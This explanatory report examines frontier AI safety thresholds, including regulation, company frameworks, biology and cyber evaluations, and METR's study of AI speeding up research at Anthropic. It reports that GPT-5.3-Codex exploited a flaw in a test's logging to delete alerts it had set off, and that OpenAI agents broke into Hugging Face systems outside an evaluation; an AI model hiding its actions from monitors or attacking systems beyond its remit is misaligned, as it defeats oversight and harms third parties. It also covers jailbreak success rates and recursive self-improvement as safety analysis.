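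Better training methods also weaken the link between compute and ability. If the computation needed to reach a given ability fell to a third each year, after two years developers could match a model at the EU's line with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses while answering, which can greatly affect what it achieves. Still, Koessler and colleagues approve of the EU's approach because crossing the line leads to closer examination and precautions rather than a ban.

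California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including that they must publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which comes into force in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

Revenue is easy to verify from a company's accounts, and a revenue threshold is a reasonable way to spare small firms expensive paperwork. But revenue doesn't indicate how dangerous a company's model is. A start-up with rich investors could train a very capable model before selling anything, and would escape the heavier duties.

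California largely lets companies choose their own capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of fines gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep separate documents for legal compliance. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complains that Anthropic's legal document is weaker than its main policy and has no binding rules for models the company uses internally.

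### Criticisms and replies

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. The scores involve some judgement, rate what companies promised rather than what they did, and predate the 2026 revisions.

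Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance in 2024, reasoning that fixed tests can miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. The field is also young, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus to build on. But a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so immature science explains only part of the problem. The difficulty of choosing a test justifies revising trigger scores often, but not withholding them. A company could announce the trigger for each test before running it and explain any later change.

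Vague wording also makes it hard to tell what a company will do once a model crosses a threshold. METR counted eight policies with conditions for halting development, but Stelling and colleagues found that most companies say only that they "may consider" such steps. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't state how sure it has to be that its safeguards work, and had not yet decided what it would do at the Critical level.

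Companies also judge for themselves whether their models have crossed the thresholds they set. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer approve the risk assessment, and outside review is required only in limited circumstances. Most experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey saw conflicts of interest as a problem, and most wanted companies to disclose publicly when a model exceeds a threshold.

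Companies can reply that outsiders lack the necessary access and that publishing every detail would help attackers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that much of the information should stay confidential. They propose that independent auditors see it under strict conditions, as financial auditors do, and they define four levels of assurance. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the fourth they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, and say that nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

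Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for compulsory independent testing, with regulators able to block training or release. Such a law would address the objection to self-assessment much better than any company policy could, although regulators would still need good tests.

Anthropic's February rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) drew the angriest criticism. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi says the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, defends the change on different grounds in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, arguing that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments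 the company won't follow.

GovAI's point is fair, but a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes expensive is of little use to anyone planning around it. Anthropic delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. This shows that a company can slow down without a binding promise, but not that it will do so when a competitor is about to overtake it.

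The remaining criticism is that risk can increase step by step when companies measure a model's risk against the risk from models already available. Suppose every developer may release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market. After ten releases at that limit, all within the rule, the riskiest model is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the riskiest one at the start. The comparison does have some justification, because withholding a model does little good if people can get an equally dangerous one elsewhere.

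Anthropic's policy includes some protection against this drift. If the company relies heavily on such a comparison, its board and an oversight trust must approve the decision, and it must publicly acknowledge when the absolute risk is high. One of its weapons thresholds also uses a fixed baseline, comparing what a team could do with the model to what it could do if the best AI models available were those of 2023. This prevents each release from raising the baseline for the next, but testers will find it increasingly hard to recruit people who work as if it were still 2023.

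## Thresholds for biological and cyber capability

Like Anthropic's, other developers' thresholds for biological weapons depend on comparing what people can do with a model to what they could do without it. According to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, six leading companies had adopted versions of the same threshold. A model crosses it if, compared with other available resources, it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon.

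The companies have not agreed on a definition of "significantly", and in May 2025 they used different baselines. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023. Amazon and Meta used whatever was publicly available at the time. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's, even if both companies agreed about what it could do.

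### From knowledge questions to laboratory work

Developers can start with inexpensive tests and move to more expensive ones if the results worry them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes such a sequence. A developer first compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it has already judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer tests whether the new model removes a particular obstacle, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. If no obstacle seems to remain, it can have novices attempt a harmless version of the dangerous work, with and without the model.

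Multiple-choice questions about biology show what a model knows. Troubleshooting tests come closer to laboratory work, because the model reads about an experiment that went wrong and has to explain how to fix it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three such tests:

| Test | Questions | Experts' score | Models' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 108, on published procedures with errors added | Median 42% | All below the median expert |
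| Virology troubleshooting | 350 unpublished questions, with images | Median 22.1% | All above the median expert |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156, on procedures that are not online | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | GPT-5.3-Codex about level with its predecessors |

The same models beat the typical expert on one test and lost on another, so whether a model is "better than experts" depends heavily on the questions. Experts who score 22% on a written test may also do much better in a laboratory, where they can look things up and try again.

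OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. On another OpenAI test, GPT-5.2 refused or deflected 30% of the questions, which made it look less knowledgeable than it was. Counting refusals as correct is sensible for a safety decision, since an attacker may find a way around them, but it would be a bad way to compare models' knowledge.

Some studies measure what people do with a model's help. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. They would still have to carry out the procedure.

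### The trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could do the laboratory work itself. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.

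The five tasks imitated the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded.

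With only nine successes, this is weak evidence either way. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut completions by three-quarters or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

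After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, although they put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. Analyses chosen after seeing the data deserve less trust than planned ones, but several other measures also favoured AI. For example, 69% of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and the people with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average.

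Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why models that do well on benchmarks helped so little. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer, and the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. However, those who used AI more were not significantly better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to show than to describe.

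### Why precaution and trial evidence can disagree

OpenAI was already treating its recent models as High in biology when the trial's results appeared. Anthropic later judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's threshold for known weapons but not for novel ones. These decisions can look inconsistent with the trial, which found no significant effect.

They are compatible because a developer asks whether it can rule out a dangerous level of help, while a trial estimates the average effect. Suppose a company decides that doubling a novice's chance of success would be "significant". The trial neither shows nor rules out that the 2025 models did this. A company that has to show its model is safe would therefore add safeguards, while one that waits for proof of danger would not, even if both accepted the trial's results.

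The trial also measured ordinary novices over eight weeks, while safety policies focus on the most capable and determined attackers. For its 2025 threshold, Anthropic assumed that attackers had funding and up to a year. The models have improved since the trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. But the work was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them.

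The trial gives good reason to doubt that a model with a high benchmark score makes a novice dangerous, but it is weak grounds for removing safeguards from much newer models. Repeating it with current models would be more useful if the trial were large enough. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Testing easier tasks would require fewer people but provide less evidence about the complete sequence.

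### Single challenges, networks and time horizons

Researchers can test cyberattacks from start to finish more easily, because a simulated network is safe to attack. The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. On OpenAI's set, scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Each challenge tests one or a few skills, while a real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines.

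A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a range that imitates a company's network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's individual expert-level challenges.

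AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Two equally good versions would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence of improvement. But the newer version also finished a second range, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

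A small improvement in reliability at each step can double how often a model finishes the task. If all 32 steps were equally hard and every mistake ended the attempt, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough.

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than many real networks because they have no human defenders and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. In the published tests, the model also started with access to the network. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but AISI cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

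AISI also calculates time horizons, using a separate set of shorter cyber tasks and an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI says it is unclear whether they are part of a new, faster trend.

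The test is close to its ceiling. It has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. To keep scores below 100%, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, compared with up to 100 million on its ranges. The limit makes models easier to compare over time, but the scores understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could do.

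### OpenAI's first High classification

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A High model would remove an obstacle to cyberattacks on a large scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that each had required finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish and operating consistently. It chose a benchmark for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the threshold on all three.

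According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex's predecessor had fallen short on consistency. OpenAI measures consistency with CVE-Bench, a set of attacks on websites. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and its predecessor 87%. OpenAI ran 34 of the challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102, which could easily be due to chance. If the classification changed because of this benchmark, the change was partly due to luck.

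The improvement on OpenAI's own cyber ranges was larger, from 8 of 15 scenarios to 12. A scenario counts as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so even a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would pass a scenario about 81% of the time.

In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex found an unintended weakness in the test's logging system and used it to delete the alerts it had triggered. After OpenAI fixed the weakness, the model failed, and that is the official result. This is fair if the scenario is meant to test the planned route, but real attackers also exploit unplanned weaknesses.

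Irregular, an outside security company, tested the model on another set of multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none. OpenAI said that passing its own three tests was necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It said it had no definitive proof that the model was High, but applied the rating because it could not rule High out. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, making the stronger claim that the model "hits" High.

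OpenAI responded by training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and by monitoring its use. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyberattacks. People who often used the riskier abilities for legitimate work had to verify their identity to keep access.

### From High to Critical

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that the model met that threshold. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

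The published evidence mainly concerns the first condition. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to take control of the computer running it. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. On OpenAI's test of recent flaws, it discovered and exploited two previously unknown ones.

This is much better evidence of a dangerous ability than a high benchmark score, because the targets were real software with real defences. But the examples cover only one browser and one operating system, not "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to generalise from them or rely on evidence it did not publish. That seems reasonable when the flaws are this serious, though an outsider can't check it.

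OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It released the model on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), but at first allowed only a small group of testers to use it for advanced cybersecurity work. In tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts, since repeated attempts are easier to notice than a single one.

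The seven months between the two classifications do not measure how fast models went from High to Critical. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, but it said only that it could not rule out High for GPT-5.3-Codex, which may have been below that level.

### From a test score to expected harm

A quantitative risk model combines a test result with estimates of who would attack, whether they could get access to the AI system and whether defenders would stop them. A simple version for cyberattacks is:

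successful attacks per year = attempts × share with access × success rate on an undefended network × chance of getting past defenders

Suppose that criminals make 2,000 attempts a year, that they can get an AI system past its safeguards in 10% of them, that the system takes over an undefended network 30% of the time, and that defenders fail to stop it 20% of the time. All these numbers are invented except the 30%, which is Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones. The formula gives 12 successful attacks a year, but the answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

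| Change to one assumption | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Success rate on an undefended network rises to 60% | 24 |
| Defenders fail only 2% of the time | 1.2 |
| Criminals get access in half of their attempts | 60 |

AISI's ranges help estimate the success rate but not the other numbers. A better benchmark score could therefore double the estimated harm, while a different guess about defenders could change it tenfold.

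The model also has to subtract the attacks that would have succeeded anyway. If criminals would succeed in 3% of those 200 attempts without AI, that accounts for 6 of the 12 successful attacks, so AI adds 6. Doubling the success rate on an undefended network to 60% would triple the extra harm, from 6 attacks to 18.

The number of attempts isn't fixed, because criminals may attack more often if attacks become cheaper. Defenders can use the same AI systems to find and fix flaws first, which would lower the success rate. Multiplying the numbers also assumes they are independent, but a system that takes over a network by trying everything would probably set off more alarms.

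In biology, a trial like Hong and colleagues' measures AI's effect on people directly, which reduces guesswork. It cannot show how many people would try to make a weapon or whether they could get a laboratory and materials. If AI encouraged twice as many people to try, the risk would double even if it did not improve anyone's chance of success.

Few organisations seem ready to do such calculations well. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A rough model is still useful because it shows which assumption matters most. In the cyber example, testing models against active defenders would reduce the uncertainty more than running another set of single challenges.

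### Has the harm changed, or only the ability?

Measured ability in cybersecurity has risen sharply. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

Evidence about effects outside the tests is less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious software flaws recorded by 21 organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. Some of these organisations were using Mythos Preview to search their own software. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for this purpose, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl,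 a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined.

More recorded flaws do not necessarily mean more harm, because defenders look for flaws to repair them. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation caused damage outside the test when they broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This shows that AI agents can attack a real company, but a single incident cannot show whether successful attacks have become more common. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in.

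In biology, the evidence shows no sharp change in harm, and the newer tests show no sharp change in ability. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessors on two of OpenAI's troubleshooting tests, and the trial with mid-2025 models suggests a modest benefit at most for a typical task. These results provide little evidence about the models released since.

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the cyber abilities, so the lack of a visible rise in harm does not prove that they are harmless. Epoch AI expects that if such abilities became widely available, organisations would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. Researchers could test this by counting successful attacks on well-defended organisations before and after criminals gain access to an unrestricted model of similar ability, but the result would come too late to inform the decision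 to release that model.

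## The threshold for AI speeding up AI research

Unlike the thresholds for biological and cyber capability, which each concern one kind of harm, a threshold for automated AI research concerns how quickly a developer's models approach all the other thresholds. If AI systems do much of the research that improves AI, the next model arrives sooner and does even more of the research, which speeds up the model after it. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and they call a runaway version of it an intelligence explosion.

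Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025) explains why many safety researchers fear AI speeding up AI research more than any single dangerous ability. Tom Davidson, of the non-profit Forethought Research, thinks that fewer than a hundred top researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI. A company whose AI systems matched those people could run thousands or millions of copies. One estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, is that progress could become two to 20 times as fast.

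Faster progress also shrinks safety margins. Suppose a developer needs six months to build safeguards, and its models normally take a year to get from its warning level to its danger level. If progress doubles in speed, the models take only six months, and any delay means the safeguards come too late. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each model also spends less time in testing before it starts helping to build its successor.

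### A simple model of the feedback loop

Growth economists have a simple way to describe such a loop. If *A* is the capability of AI, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant, then:

percentage growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

The number *λ* (lambda) is the return to research effort. If it is 0.7, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.62 times as fast (2^0.7), because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The number *β* (beta) is how fast ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.5, each doubling of capability slows further progress by a factor of 1.41 (2^0.5).

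Once AI systems do all the research, effort rises in proportion to capability, so *A* can take the place of *R*:

percentage growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

The outcome depends on whether *λ* − *β* is above or below zero. In the example it is +0.2. The extra research effort outweighs the harder ideas, and each doubling of capability takes 0.87 times as long as the last. At −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year:

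| *λ* − *β* | Second doubling | Sixth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 10.4 months | 6 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 24 months | 20.2 years |

In the top row, the doubling times add up to less than eight years no matter how many there are, so capability would become infinite within eight years. That is impossible, so some limit outside the model has to stop the process, but the model can't be used to predict when. In the bottom row, progress continues but keeps slowing down. Fairly small changes in two quantities that are hard to measure can switch the outcome from one row to the other.

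The most important thing the model leaves out is compute. Researchers test ideas by training models, and adding AI researchers doesn't add chips. Suppose effort depends equally on researchers and computing power, so that it is the square root of their product. If AI doubles the number of researchers and the company buys no more chips, effort rises 1.41-fold and progress speeds up only 1.27-fold. Harder ideas still slow progress 1.41-fold, so each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last. With the same *λ* and *β* that produced an explosion before, progress now slows down unless the company also doubles its computing power.

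The model also assumes that people do none of the research. As long as they still do some of it, their part limits the overall speed. And the model treats capability as one number, although a system might improve quickly at writing code and slowly at choosing which experiments to run.

### Measuring how much research AI has taken over

Nobody can measure *λ* − *β* directly, so companies track things that are easier to count. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code. That share is a poor guide to the pace of research because writing code is only part of a researcher's job. If writing code used to take 30% of a researcher's time and AI now does 80% of it instantly, the researcher can work at most about 1.3 times as fast.

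The volume of code has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculates that the eightfold increase implies coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a big assumption, because a model that writes three lines where a programmer would write one triples the count without adding anything. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

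Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. This index is closer to measuring the behaviour that matters than a count of lines of code is, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share could also rise because Claude makes small experiments so easy to run that researchers request many more of them, while people still make the decisions that determine progress. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates the index to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly to near-full automation by the end of that year, but a few months of data are weak support for a forecast that far ahead.

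OpenAI uses milestones instead. In September 2026 it said it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Its next goal, set for March 2028, is an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). These milestones are easy to understand, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has reached them, and its agents were still failing at most of its two-to-four-hour tasks the following month. The intern milestone also doesn't measure how much faster research goes.

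One way to measure the speedup is to ask staff directly. Anthropic's employees reported a roughly 12-fold speedup in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Such estimates tend to be too high. METR (2026) puts the average overestimate at 40 percentage points, in line with its 2025 trial of programmers. METR still considers surveys useful because they are cheap and easy to run inside AI companies. But METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on one in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the coarse answer options and how the questions were framed.

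Even an accurate survey of staff would measure researchers' productivity, not the pace of progress that the threshold is about. In the example where computing power counts as much as researchers, doubling researchers' productivity makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. Doubling the pace takes a sevenfold productivity gain, and a 12-fold gain makes progress 2.4 times as fast. The exponents are invented, but the example shows how staff could truthfully report large productivity gains while the company's progress sped up much less.

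A capability index avoids this problem because it measures the models the research produces, regardless of what went into it. If a company's models gain 20 index points in a year where they used to gain 10, its rate of progress on the index has doubled. The index can't show whether AI caused the change, though. Zinner (2026) also points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that by the time scores reveal a faster trend, the research behind the scored models is over.

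OpenAI has proposed another measure of output, the perplexity of models after initial training, according to Zvi's *AI #196* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI published how its own models' perplexity has improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. This measure doesn't depend on a choice of benchmarks, but it would miss gains from later training, such as reinforcement learning.

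### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Four METR researchers studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's forecasts for a future model, its staff surveys, and figures on training compute, staffing and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and in a few cases the company withheld information it considered too sensitive.

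Their main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They found that scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. From all their evidence, the researchers estimate that the current pace on well-specified tasks is around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

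The result depends on which models the analysis includes. Infobae reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (a document Anthropic publishes with each model) gave 1.7, and that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate drops further when the analysis includes other companies' models:

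| Estimate of Anthropic's acceleration | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, adding newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR, adding other companies' models | 1.4 |
| METR, range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute did grow, but it had been growing before. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but Rodriguez says these can't explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI. If the pace has doubled and that share refers to the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

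The finding surprised METR, which had thought a marked acceleration would require a remarkable increase in other inputs, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still mostly assists people and makes few fully autonomous contributions.

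Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, which was originally about 100 pages long. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, explained the redactions in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details are commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. The second reason has some merit, but it would apply to almost any convincing evidence of this kind.

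METR is also not fully independent of the companies it studies. It takes no payment from them but accepts free model access and tokens, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mother Jones adds that this access depends on company policy, so a company that disliked a report could decline to invite METR back. In this case, METR published a conclusion awkward for Anthropic shortly before the company's planned stock-market listing.

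### Reasons to doubt the doubling

The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, which are also the tasks on which reinforcement learning works best. If Anthropic put more effort into such training after October 2025, the index could rise faster while the models' judgement improved at the same pace as before. METR acknowledges this possibility, but it also saw signs that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

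The comparison period may also have been unusually slow. For example, if Anthropic's models gained 10 index points a year before October 2025 and 19 afterwards, but a normal rate would have been 13, the true acceleration is a factor of about 1.5, not 1.9. The estimate is lower when other companies' models are included, which fits this explanation because Anthropic may partly have been catching up. It could also mean that Anthropic is accelerating more than its competitors.

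A third possibility is that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at its usual rate. Zvi says one can argue this from the released models alone, but he thinks the unreleased models rule it out because they continue the steeper trend. These models are the best evidence against a single jump, but METR had only three recent ones, and their scores cover a few months.

These doubts don't make it likely that the pace is unchanged. The interval for the index starts at 1.5, and most of METR's alternative analyses would have to be wrong in the same direction for there to be no change. But "twice as fast" is a rough description of progress on well-specified tasks at one company.

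### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Zinner explains that Anthropic's scaling policy gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated research. One is for a model to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to this.

The other is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning two years of baseline progress in one year. Anthropic has to compare the current pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

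In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was less than twofold. It was fairly confident that the 2025 speedup had other causes, but thought AI had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then. In September, it again found no sustained twofold acceleration.

METR checked the August claim against a private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that the report's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold at that point.

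Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in November. After reading Anthropic's policy and her colleagues' study of the company, she wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already. McCandlish, replying to the study rather than to Cotra's reading of it, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to say by how much. He promised a report on where the company stood relative to its policy.

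Anthropic's legal filings for its stock-market listing changed over the same weeks. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

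These statements are consistent, because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Cotra and Anthropic now agree that the threshold is met, but differ on whether the doubling has already occurred. The data can't settle that, because an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes values well below and well above two, so arguing over whether the figure is 1.9 or 2 is pointless. A threshold that relies on expectations makes sense when the evidence lags, since waiting for proof would mean acting late. But it also makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and it redacted the forecasts that METR saw.

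The consequences of meeting the threshold are less definite than the threshold itself. Under its policy, Anthropic plans by this stage to record critical activity in its AI development and use AI to look for threats from insiders, including its own models. It also plans to test systematically whether its models are aligned, and to find more ways around its safeguards through internal testing than outside participants find through its reward programme. In the November filing, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications of having met the threshold.

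### Whether the loop sustains itself

A doubled pace does not show that an intelligence explosion has begun, because AI could be helping Anthropic's staff move twice as fast while the company still needs more chips every year to keep up that pace. Cunningham and co-authors estimate that the feedback loop is not yet self-sustaining. In the simple model, a loop sustains itself if capability gains alone produce enough research to keep progress from slowing. This requires *λ* − *β* to be at least zero after allowing for limits such as compute.

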